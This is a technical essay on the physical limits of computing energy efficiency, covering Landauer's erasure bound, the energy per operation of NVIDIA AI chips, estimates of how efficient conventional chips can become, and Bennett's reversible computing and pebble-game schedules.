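De Garis's femtosecond is far outside the range of these results. In the fastest cantilever erasures, each of the two main steps lasted about six vibrations of the cantilever. Even a hydrogen molecule, one of the fastest-vibrating molecules, takes about eight femtoseconds to vibrate once. If a bit is the position of an atom, erasing it in one femtosecond would probably release much more heat than kT ln 2.

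### Barriers for reliable logic

Logic signals, like stored bits, need an energy barrier to keep heat from flipping them. The probability of finding a signal in the wrong state is about exp(-E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the wrong state from the right one. Each extra 2.3 kT of E makes errors ten times rarer.

Computers need very low error rates because they switch so many times. A chip with 10^11 elements that each switch a billion times a second has 10^20 chances to fail every second. At 40 kT it would make about 400 errors a second, and at 64 kT about one every two years. Frank gives the example of an error probability of 10^-40, which takes 92 kT. A machine that makes 10^40 flips a second would still average one error a second at that probability.

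Frank doubts that the energy of a practical bit will ever fall much below 40 kT at room temperature, which is roughly the minimum energy needed to flip a bit in a femtosecond. He also argues that error-correcting codes can't avoid this energy requirement. For example, storing three copies with energy E each and taking a majority vote gives an error probability of about 3 exp(-2E/kT). A single bit with the same total energy, 3E, would have a lower error probability of exp(-3E/kT).

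A bit held by a high barrier can be erased with little heat. The particle in the feedback trap had a barrier of 13 kT, but erasing the bit released only about 0.7 kT because the team lowered the barrier first. Ordinary chips instead clear a 1 by connecting its wire to ground, which turns all of the stored energy into heat. The practical minimum for such circuits is therefore tens of kT per operation, and real chips use far more.

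Cooling a computer can't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit unless its surroundings are cold too. The bound is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4 K can release as little as 3.8 x 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at 300 K. But a refrigerator then has to move this heat to a room at 300 K, and even a perfect one needs 74 joules of work for every joule it removes. This brings the total back to 2.9 x 10^-21 joules. The same holds for the barrier, because erasing or discarding a bit creates the same entropy at any temperature, and the outside world has to absorb it. Cooling can still reduce other losses, such as transistor leakage.

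### Norton's objection

Most physicists accept the bound, but it has had persistent critics. The best known is John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, who argues that the usual proofs are circular or rest on mistakes.

The charge of circularity goes back to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. This would create a temperature difference without any work and break the second law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, argued that the demon must eventually erase its memory, and that the heat of erasure cancels its gains. In the late 1990s, Norton and John Earman replied that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If the second law applies to the demon, then the argument has already assumed that the demon fails, and if the law might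 not apply, it can't be used to derive the heat of erasure.

Bennett replied in 2003, conceding that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law but maintaining that it still explains where the demon must give off heat. This seems enough for computer engineering, because an engineer who wants to know how much heat a chip must give off can take the second law for granted. The circularity matters only to someone trying to defend the law itself.

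Norton also objects to giving a random bit an entropy of k ln 2. He argues that the molecule is always on one side or the other, and that not knowing which side doesn't give it thermodynamic entropy. He thinks the entropy comes from removing the partition and letting the molecule spread out. This step is wasteful, and nobody has proved that every method of erasure needs it.

The experiments bear on this only partly. Bérut and colleagues knew where the bead was before each run, but their procedure didn't use that knowledge, and the average heat released still approached kT ln 2, so the heat doesn't depend on the experimenter's ignorance. However, they began by lowering the barrier, which is the kind of step Norton blames for the heat.

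James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a different proof in 2007, which doesn't assign entropy to random data. Suppose a device could erase a bit while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat. We could take a one-molecule gas, record the molecule's side in a memory, and let the gas push a piston outwards, which turns kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. Erasing the memory with the device would return everything to its starting point with some work left over. Repeating the cycle would, on average, turn heat into work without limit, which the second law forbids.

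Norton replied that this proof ignores thermal fluctuations where they matter most. A piston light enough for one molecule to push gently would jump about at random. In his analysis, any molecular-scale process must create entropy to reach its end state and stay there. For the odds of completion to be 20 to 1, it must create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, which is more than four times the entropy in Landauer's bound. If every step creates this much entropy, erasure is not the only step that must produce heat, and reversible logic does not reduce the total.

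This is the more serious objection, and the laboratory tests don't address it. Jun and colleagues deliberately counted only the work done on the particle and left out the camera, the light source and the computer that controlled it. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, 1985) describes a design that better answers the objection, in which a single mechanism moves all the parts of a computer together. The machine then has to dissipate energy to make success likely only once, for the shared motion, and not separately for every gate. Ladyman and Katie Robertson have also defended the 2007 proof, but Norton has not accepted it. The dispute can hardly help de Garis. If Norton is right about fluctuations, small machines give off more heat than Landauer's bound requires, which would also threaten the reversible computing de Garis relies on.

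### The heat of an Avogadro machine

If de Garis's hand-held machine erased a bit at each of its 10^40 flips a second, it would give off at least 2.9 x 10^19 watts at 300 K, more than 160 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each flip instead dissipated the energy of a 92 kT barrier, as it would in ordinary circuits, the machine would give off 4 x 10^21 watts.

By Sandberg's figure, the energy of one chemical bond equals the minimum heat of about 210 erasures. If each atom erased one bit every femtosecond, it would release enough heat within about a fifth of a picosecond to break one of its bonds, and the machine would break apart before a cooling system could help.

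A cooler machine, running on 100 watts, could still erase up to 3.5 x 10^22 bits a second, which is 3.5 million times de Garis's figure for the brain. If it discarded 60 kT at each operation to keep errors rare, it could perform 4 x 10^20 operations a second, or 40,000 times his figure. Conventional logic at this power could therefore deliver between four and seven of the 24 orders of magnitude that de Garis claimed. The other 17 or more depend on computing without erasure.

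## How efficient conventional chips can become

A reliable switch in ordinary logic has to discard tens of kT of energy, or about 2 x 10^-19 joules, but real chips use far more. Engineers measure energy efficiency in floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J), which means little unless the length of the numbers in bits is also given.

### Where the energy goes

Every wire and transistor gate on a chip has a capacitance C, so raising it to the supply voltage V takes a charge of CV. The supply provides CV² of energy to deliver this charge. Half of that energy turns into heat in the transistor that carries the current, regardless of the transistor's size or the speed of its input (Thornton 2026, *RENESIS*). The other half stays on the wire or gate and becomes heat when the signal returns to 0.

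Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.7 volts, switching a one-millimetre wire on and off therefore uses about 100 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for the main kinds of energy use:

| Event | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in 100 picoseconds | about 0.001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
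| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Fetching two 16-bit numbers from DRAM uses about a thousand times as much energy as multiplying them, so a processor has to use each number it fetches many times. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number. Based on the figures in the table, at full speed its arithmetic would use about 150 watts and its memory about 130. That leaves more than half of its 700 watts for moving data within the chip, control logic, clock signals and leakage.

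The split varies with the design and the task. *Exploring the Performance Improvement of Tensor Processing Engines* reports that in one of Google's AI chips, the multipliers and the adders that sum their results use 52% of the on-chip power. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a proposed chip for controlling robots in which reading DRAM uses 51% of the energy.

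Leakage could have become the largest part of a chip's power use. At 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a typical figure for older designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts. In the 2010s, chipmakers switched to transistors with the gate wrapped around three sides of the channel. At the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for these transistors, the H100 would leak only 0.01 watts.

An idle processor can still use substantial power. *FCDC* (2026) reports about 70 watts for an idle NVIDIA A40, an older processor with a 300-watt limit, though this covers the whole board. On short calculations, the A40 used 20 to 1,800 times as much energy as a model of its arithmetic and memory predicted, mostly because the model left out this idle power.

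Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured the power draw of two newer NVIDIA processors, the B200 and B300. Both drew 95 to 97% of their power limit on an image model made up of a few large matrix multiplications. On another image model, with many small steps, the B300 drew 36% of its limit and processed a third as many images per joule as the B200. Calculations from makers' specifications therefore give the efficiency of a chip kept busy with the work it does best.

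### Koomey's law and the chips of 2026

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the long-run growth in computers' energy efficiency. According to Ho and colleagues, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. Growth slowed once supply voltages stopped falling. The 2.7-year doubling time also fits graphics processors, which include most AI chips, when they work with 32-bit numbers, over the 15 years to 2023. At that pace, efficiency would have risen about 800-fold between 2000 and 2026, compared with about 160,000-fold at the earlier pace.

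The table below shows NVIDIA's published peak rates divided by each chip's maximum power. The rates are "dense", meaning they don't count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For Rubin, the 2026 model, NVIDIA advertises 50 x 10^15 4-bit operations a second, but the dense figure is 35 x 10^15. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin don't include its power, so the table uses 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

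| Processor | Maximum power (W) | 16-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | 4-bit FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 x 10^12 | 2.9 x 10^12 | Not supported |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 | 2.1 x 10^12 | 4.2 x 10^12 | 8.3 x 10^12 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 | 1.8 x 10^12 | 3.6 x 10^12 | 1.1 x 10^13 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 to 2,300 | 1.7 to 2.2 x 10^12 | 7.6 to 9.7 x 10^12 | 1.5 to 1.9 x 10^13 |

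A whole data centre is, in theory, only slightly less efficient. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. At their peak rates, the chips would perform 1.4 x 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, or 1.6 x 10^12 16-bit ones.

How fast efficiency has improved since 2022 depends on the number format. At 8 bits, efficiency has doubled every 2.3 to 2.8 years, close to Koomey's later rate. At 16 bits, it has improved at a rate that would take more than six years to double it. But if we compare each chip at its shortest format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for Rubin, efficiency has doubled about every year and a half, as it did before 2000.

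### Better transistors and shorter numbers

Comparing the H100 with Blackwell Ultra shows how much of this comes from the number format, because TSMC makes them with closely related processes (4N and 4NP). NVIDIA advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, comparing 4-bit work on the new chip with 8-bit work on the old one. Blackwell Ultra uses twice the power, which accounts for a factor of 2, and it runs 4-bit work three times as fast as 8-bit work. The remaining factor of 1.25 is the gain in efficiency at the same precision over three years.

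Even the factor of 3 isn't entirely due to shorter numbers. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more 4-bit speed than Blackwell, but NVIDIA gave up speed in formats that matter less for AI. According to its specifications, as quoted in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), the rate for 8-bit integers fell from 4.5 x 10^15 to 0.15 x 10^15 operations a second, and the rate for 64-bit numbers fell by a similar factor.

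Rubin's figures are harder to separate. Its 8-bit rate is more than four times its 16-bit rate, while Blackwell's is only twice, which suggests that Rubin's designers put little of the new silicon into 16-bit work. Rubin may also not need its full power for that work, so its true 16-bit efficiency could be higher than the table shows. The power saving that TSMC claims for N2 would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 1.43. Better transistors still improve efficiency, but by much less than the headline figures.

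Shorter number formats will soon run out, since going from four bits to one takes only two more halvings. Preserving accuracy already uses up some of the saving at 4 bits. In NVIDIA's format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes about 4.5 bits.

### The estimate of a 200-fold margin

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient a chip could be if engineers optimised it for energy but kept the basic design of today's processors. Such a chip is digital, represents bits with electric charge, keeps its memory separate from its logic, and turns nearly all its stored energy into heat at every switch. They assumed 4-bit numbers and temperatures near 300 K. The energy per operation is then

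E = QN + cLNV².

The first term is the energy of switching transistors. Each operation switches N transistors, and each dissipates Q. The second term is the energy of charging wires, with one wire per transistor switch. The wires have average length L and capacitance c per unit length, and V is the supply voltage.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 x 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
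| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre, c | 2 x 10^-11 F | 2 x 10^-10 F |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

To estimate N, the team started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can usually save a few. Typically only about a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, which gives the lower figure of 30. For the upper figure of 3,000, they assumed that control logic and other overheads multiply the 300 by ten, with no saving from idle transistors. This overhead seemed realistic because they attributed at least a third of the H100's transistors to 16-bit arithmetic, about ten times as many as the multipliers alone should need.

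The upper value of c is today's capacitance, which has hardly changed in over a decade. For L, they estimated that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, five times the distance between neighbouring gates. They applied the same factor to the 38-nanometre gate spacing that the industry's roadmap expects in 2037, and to 2.5 nanometres, the smallest transistor width they thought possible.

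In theory, a transistor can still switch at about 0.036 volts, but no lower. Near that voltage, it passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. Circuits also run more slowly at low voltages, so they leak current for longer during each operation. Some studies find that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, while another argues that practical circuits need at least 0.5.

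The team then drew values at random from these ranges many times, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling. Within each range, they gave every factor of ten the same weight. They also let the quantities vary together to different degrees, because nobody knows how strongly one depends on another.

The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 x 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Taken separately, transistors and wires each give a midpoint of nearly 2 x 10^16. The combined figure is lower because in most draws one of the two uses much more energy than the other and largely determines the total.

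To compare this with the H100, the team assumed that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits. Under this assumption, the estimate becomes 2.9 x 10^14 16-bit FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50% chance that progress stops before this point.

### Problems with the inputs

The paper contains two errors that hardly matter. It gives kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 x 10^-21 joules, which is the value of kT, but the model doesn't use this number directly. The paper also gives a range for wires alone of 1.5 x 10^13 to 1.3 x 10^18 FLOP/J, but its parameters imply 2.4 x 10^13 to 1.3 x 10^19. A rough calculation from the parameters gives a combined mean of about 5 x 10^15, so the second error doesn't seem to have affected the result.

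A more serious problem is that several inputs look optimistic. The lowest value of Q is about 7 kT, a barrier so low that heat would put about one signal in 1,400 in the wrong state, far too many for ordinary logic. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for exact logic at about 100 kT, or 4 x 10^-19 joules, which is more than twice the midpoint of the range for Q.

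The calculated wire length also depends on the assumption that the H100 runs at about 1 volt. At 0.7 volts, the wires would be twice as long. The 30 switches in the best case cover only the multiplication, but a chip also has to add up the products. According to *Exploring the Performance Improvement of Tensor Processing Engines* (2025), adders take up 61% of the logic area in a typical unit that sums its results in 32 bits.

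Correcting the switching energy and the wire length would roughly halve the estimate, to about 2 x 10^15. This is well within the stated uncertainty, but the corrections make the limit more likely to be below 4.7 x 10^15 than above it.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the estimate unchanged, with a central value of 5 x 10^15 FLOP/J and a range of about 1.6 x 10^14 to 10^17. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the paper behind that estimate for a much more pessimistic limit of about 100 fJ per operation. This appears to be a misreading, since the estimate comes to 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one. Blackwell Ultra already uses slightly less than 100 fJ per 4-bit operation, according to its specifications.

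### Does energy fall with the square of precision?

The square rule comes from long multiplication. Two 4-digit numbers require 16 single-digit multiplications and two 16-digit numbers require 256, so moving from 16 bits to 4 should save a factor of 16.

Measured speeds show a smaller gain. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that a B200 reached 1,926 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 3,851 trillion at 8 bits and 7,700 trillion at 4 bits. The paper's absolute figures may be unreliable, because its 8-bit rate for the older H200 is about 50% above NVIDIA's stated maximum. But the ratios between the B200's speeds agree with the specifications. Going from 16 bits to 4 made the chip about 4 times as fast, while the square rule predicts 16 times.

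The paper doesn't give the power used for each format. Zand and colleagues found that large 16-bit multiplications bring the B200 close to its power limit, but they didn't test 4-bit ones. If 4-bit work also runs at the limit, it is about four times as efficient as 16-bit work. If it runs well below the limit, the gain is larger, but it would have to use only a quarter of the power to be 16 times as efficient.

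The difference is even smaller when running a whole language model. In the B200 tests, a model ran 2 to 2.5 times as fast with its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stored in 4 bits instead of 16, but a standard measure of its prediction error rose by 8 to 9%. Zand and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers gave a 70-billion-parameter model no advantage over the better of two 16-bit formats, probably because the software was immature.

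Smaller experimental designs help explain why. *A Flexible Precision Scaling Deep Neural Network Accelerator with Efficient Weight Combination* (2025) describes a design that shortens both of the numbers it multiplies. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes it 3.7 times as efficient, close to the square rule's factor of 4. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) describes one that shortens only one of the two numbers. Going from 8 bits to 2 makes it 3.3 times as efficient, slightly less than the proportional gain of 4 times.

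When numbers use fewer bits, the energy of the multiplier falls roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the energy of wires and memory falls only in proportion. Parts such as control logic hardly benefit. The adders that sum the products don't shrink much either, because their width depends mainly on how many products they sum.

The square rule can also overstate how much computation long formats need. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, built each 64-bit matrix multiplication from 59 multiplications in 4-bit by working with remainders. Under the rule, it would take 256. On the B300, which has little 64-bit hardware, their 4-bit method ran up to 83 times faster than the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that nine 16-bit multiplications can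 replace one 32-bit multiplication with about 40% better energy efficiency on a Blackwell chip.

The 207-fold figure therefore depends on the H100's 16-bit rate. Applying the same square rule to its 8-bit rate gives a margin of about 410. Rubin is a better comparison because it does 4-bit arithmetic, so its rate needs no conversion. It is 240 to 310 times less efficient than the estimated limit, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. After four years of new chips, the estimated limit is still about as far away, mainly because the H100's 4-bit efficiency was hypothetical.

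### Memory, analog computing and light

Ho and colleagues treated the short wires inside the arithmetic units as representative of the whole chip, so their estimate largely leaves out the energy used to read memory. At 5,000 fJ per bit, fetching a 4-bit number from DRAM uses as much energy as 94,000 operations at the estimated limit. Rubin can perform about 900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one such number. If future chips also fetched one number per 900 operations, and each fetch still used the same energy, memory alone would limit them to about 4.6 x 10^13 FLOP/J, two to three times Rubin's efficiency.

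That figure for DRAM is probably too high for the newest memory, which sits next to the processor, but the gap is still large. To get close to the limit, engineers would have to make memory access use much less energy or reuse data far more. In-memory computing, which does the arithmetic inside or beside the memory cells, is one way to do this. The estimate excludes such designs by definition, but they would mainly help real chips approach the limit.

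Analog computing might go beyond the digital limit. An analog circuit represents a number by the size of a voltage or charge, so a single element can multiply two numbers and a shared wire can add up the results. The drawback is thermal noise, which makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate. Storing 4 bits as one of 16 levels takes roughly 0.1 fJ if the levels are far enough apart that noise almost never turns one into its neighbour. That is about half the energy of a 4-bit operation at the digital limit. Each extra bit halves the gap between levels and so quadruples the energy. At 8 bits the analog version would need about 27 fJ, roughly 30 times as much as the digital one.

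Neural networks can tolerate some errors, which helps analog designs. If typical noise can be as large as half the gap between levels, the 4-bit figure falls to about 0.004 fJ, a fiftieth of the digital limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations* similarly argues that such workloads could run below the 100 kT minimum for exact logic. These figures leave out the circuits that convert results back to digital numbers, which a large model would need to do constantly.

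Optical links save energy over longer distances because the energy needed to charge a wire grows with its length, whereas a light signal uses energy mainly for conversion at each end. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, an NVIDIA network switch with optical connections built into the chip package is in full production. Such links can reduce the 1,000 to 10,000 fJ per bit needed to send data between chips. They can't replace the wires in the 200-fold estimate, because those wires are at most 190 nanometres long, several times shorter than the wavelength of the light the links use.

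A 100-watt processor at the estimated limit would perform 4.7 x 10^17 four-bit operations a second. With 300 switches per operation, that is 1.4 x 10^20 bit flips a second, about 14,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain and 20 orders of magnitude below his figure for the hand-held machine. The estimate does not cover designs that recover the energy of each switch, and only those designs could close most of the gap to the hand-held machine.

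## Computing without erasing information

A chip that recovers the energy of each switch must still give off heat for every random bit it erases, so de Garis's machine needs programs that erase almost nothing. Landauer doubted that useful programs of this kind were possible. A computer could save everything it would otherwise overwrite, but its memory would fill up, and erasing it would release the heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear the memory without erasing information.

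### Gates that keep their inputs

An AND gate isn't logically reversible, because its output doesn't always reveal its inputs:

| Inputs | AND |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 |

*Rethinking Quantum Circuits* (2026) points out that the gate is still deterministic, since its inputs always settle its output.

Two reversible gates are named after Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin, who worked on them at MIT. Both have three inputs and three outputs. The Toffoli gate leaves its first two inputs unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. The Fredkin gate leaves its first input unchanged and swaps the other two if the first is 1.

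| Inputs | Toffoli outputs | Fredkin outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

Each pattern appears exactly once in each output column, so the outputs determine the inputs. Applying any of the gates twice restores the original inputs, because the second flip or swap cancels the first.

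To make an AND gate from a Toffoli gate, we set the third input to 0. The third output is then 1 only when the first two inputs are both 1. Setting the third input to 1 gives the opposite output, which is NAND, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates.

The drawback is that Toffoli gates produce extra outputs. An ordinary AND gate has one output, while a Toffoli gate used as an AND has three, including copies of both inputs. A large circuit built this way fills up with "garbage bits", and erasing them would release the heat that the gates were meant to avoid.

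### Compute, copy, uncompute

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how a computer can get rid of these bits without erasing them:

1. Run the program, and record enough about each step to undo it.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards. This undoes each step and clears its record.

At the end, the computer holds only the input and the copied answer. The input and the program completely determine the history, so the computer can remove it by reversing the steps that produced it.

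For example, three Toffoli gates can compute whether a, b and c are all 1, using two extra bits, w and r, that start at 0. The first gate puts a AND b into w. The second flips r if w and c are both 1, which puts the answer into r. The third, needed only for cleanup, repeats the first and returns w to 0.

Bennett proved the general case for Turing machines, simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If an ordinary machine takes v steps to produce an answer λ symbols long, the reversible one takes 4v + 4λ + 5 steps and needs v + 1 squares of tape for its history. The factor of four in 4v arises because running forwards and backwards doubles the number of steps, and splitting each step into two simpler ones, one that writes and one that moves the tape, doubles it again. Yves Lecerf had described reversible programming earlier, but according to Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's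 Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Lecerf's work attracted little attention, perhaps because he treated it as pure mathematics.

A general-purpose reversible computer has to keep its input. If it added two numbers and kept only the sum, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 would both leave 4, and it couldn't run backwards. When the output does determine the input, the computer can use a program for the inverse calculation to clear the input as well, provided the inverse is practical to compute. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

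De Garis was therefore about right to guess that running a computation forwards and then backwards might take twice as long, but he left out the memory needed to store its history.

### The pebble game

A program of a trillion steps needs about a trillion records. Bennett suggested dividing the program into segments. The computer runs one segment, saves its final state as a checkpoint, uncomputes the segment's history and reuses that space for the next segment. At the end it clears the checkpoints by running the whole sequence backwards. If the program itself uses a million squares of memory, a thousand segments would reduce the extra storage from 10^12 squares to about 2 x 10^9, but the computer would have to perform every step twice forwards and twice backwards.

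Computer scientists study this trade as a game played with pebbles on a line. Each position is a stage of the program, and a pebble there represents a checkpoint, a full copy of the computer's state at that stage. The input is always available at position 0. A player may place or remove a pebble only if the position just before it has one, because the computer needs the earlier state to compute or uncompute the later one. The aim is to finish with a single pebble on the last position.

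With n checkpoints, a program of n steps takes 2n − 1 moves, as Knill notes in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game* (1995). Four steps with four checkpoints therefore take seven moves. With only three checkpoints, they take nine:

| Move | Checkpoints held afterwards |
|---|---|
| Compute 1 | 1 |
| Compute 2 | 1, 2 |
| Uncompute 1 | 2 |
| Compute 3 | 2, 3 |
| Compute 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Uncompute 3 | 2, 4 |
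| Compute 1 again | 1, 2, 4 |
| Uncompute 2 | 1, 4 |
| Uncompute 1 | 4 |

The computer has to compute stage 1 a second time because it can't remove checkpoint 2 without it.

Longer programs follow the same pattern. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes three stages: reach the midpoint, continue to the end, and then clear the midpoint. Each stage is half as long as the whole program, so doubling the program's length triples the work and requires one more checkpoint to hold the midpoint. With S checkpoints, a computer can run at most 2^(S−1) steps and still clear its intermediate checkpoints, which takes 3^(S−1) moves on this schedule. The best schedules take slightly fewer moves. By Knill's formula, eight steps with four checkpoints take 25 moves instead of 27.

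*Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 1998) proves that no other strategy in the game gets further with the same number of checkpoints. It also cites a method outside the game that needs hardly more memory than the original program but can take exponentially longer.

Splitting the program into more than two parts at each level uses more checkpoints and fewer moves. For a program of about a million steps, Bennett's scheme gives these options:

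| Parts at each level | Levels | Checkpoints | Moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,999 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 298 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 55 | 47 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3,300 |

*Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the general rule that a program that takes time T and memory M can run reversibly in time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to M log T. We can make ε as small as we like, but a smaller ε requires more memory.

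Bennett (1982) observed in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that many calculations, such as the numerical solution of differential equations, can be done reversibly with no extra time or storage.

### When reversible steps cost energy

In the pebble game, each move takes time but no energy. In a real machine running at a fixed speed, each reversible move also gives off some heat, so the extra moves needed to avoid an erasure can give off more heat than the erasure would.

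In October 2026, Thumann and Soloveichik worked out the schedule that uses the least energy when erasures and reversible moves both use some. They allow a third kind of move, which erases a checkpoint whether or not the one before it is present. The best schedule depends on λ, the energy an erasure uses divided by the energy a reversible move uses. If λ is below 1, the computer should erase every checkpoint it no longer needs, and extra memory saves no energy. If λ is above 1, the best schedule for a long program is to run a fully reversible block, erase one checkpoint, and repeat.

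Suppose the computer has four checkpoints and an erasure counts as eight reversible moves. One checkpoint marks the start of the block, and the other three can cover four steps in nine moves, as in the table above. The computer then erases the old starting point. The total is 9 + 8 = 17 moves for four steps, or 4.25 a step, compared with 9 a step if it erased a checkpoint at every step. If an erasure counted as between one and seven moves, a block of three steps would be best.

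Slower operation makes reversibility more attractive. The heat of a reversible move falls towards zero as the move gets slower, while the heat of an erasure can't fall below the Landauer bound, so λ rises. But with S checkpoints a block can't be longer than 2^(S−2) steps, so a long program has to erase a checkpoint at least that often, however slowly it runs. With eight checkpoints, that is at least once every 64 steps. At higher speeds, the schedule with the fewest erasures can use more energy than the one that erases everything, for example with eight checkpoints and λ = 5.

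The proof covers programs in which each state depends only on the one before. Thumann and Soloveichik leave out the energy needed to store bits, move them and run the clock. They also treat each checkpoint as a copy of the entire state, although many programs could save and clear parts of it separately.

We can use this kind of schedule to estimate how much speed de Garis's machine would lose by running ordinary programs. Suppose all 10^24 of its bits hold checkpoints, each move takes a femtosecond, and reversible moves give off no heat. To keep the heat of erasure below 100 watts, it could hold 596 checkpoints and erase one after every 10^12 steps of the program. Under Bennett's scheme, each step would take about 62 moves, and only one checkpoint in 596 would be changing at any moment. The useful rate would be about 37,000 times lower than the raw one, which would reduce his lead of 23 or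 24 orders of magnitude by between four and five. Programs designed to be reversible would lose less.

### Ballistic, Brownian and clocked machines

Reversible programs save energy only on hardware that can run them with little friction. Bennett distinguishes three types.

A ballistic machine coasts through its calculation on its own momentum. Fredkin and Toffoli's example is a computer made of billiard balls. A ball at a given position stands for a 1 and an empty position for a 0. All the balls enter at the same time and speed, and fixed mirrors steer them towards each other. If two balls arrive at a crossing together, they bounce off each other onto new paths, and if only one arrives, it goes straight on. A ball therefore leaves on a new path only if both inputs were 1, which makes the crossing an AND gate. With perfect balls and mirrors, the machine would run at full speed and give off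 no heat.

Small errors would ruin a billiard-ball computer's calculation because the balls are round, so an error in a ball's position roughly doubles at each collision. Bennett calculated that an initial error of one part in 10^15, about what quantum uncertainty would cause for real billiard balls, makes the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even if the balls started perfectly, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble their paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths every few collisions would prevent this, but error correction is irreversible and so gives off heat. Bennett thought this heat might still be far less than the energy of the moving balls.

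Momentum can also help in less delicate machines. In *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) simulated two connected superconducting loops that each hold one bit. The state of the loops behaves like a ball in a landscape with four hollows. Letting the ball's momentum carry it into the right hollow was faster and more accurate than waiting for it to settle, and took no more energy. Their gate performs NAND but keeps one of its inputs, so it loses only half a bit on average and must release at least 0.35 kT of heat. The versions they studied typically used ten to a hundred times that much energy.

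A Brownian machine computes through the random thermal motion of its parts, which high energy barriers restrict to moving one step forwards or backwards along the program. Without a driving force, it would take about n² moves to advance n steps, as Frank notes in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005). A weak force biases it forwards. If each forward step releases an energy E, forward steps outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(E/kT), so when E is 0.1 kT the machine takes about 11 steps forwards for every 10 back.

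Living cells contain something close to this. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA, adds about 30 letters a second in bacteria and dissipates about 20 kT for each. It makes less than one mistake in 10,000 letters. Running such a copier closer to equilibrium would save energy but cause more mistakes, because it can make a mistake on any step, including steps it later reverses. Bennett estimated that a copier with that error rate would make about ten times as many mistakes if it dissipated only 0.1 kT a step.

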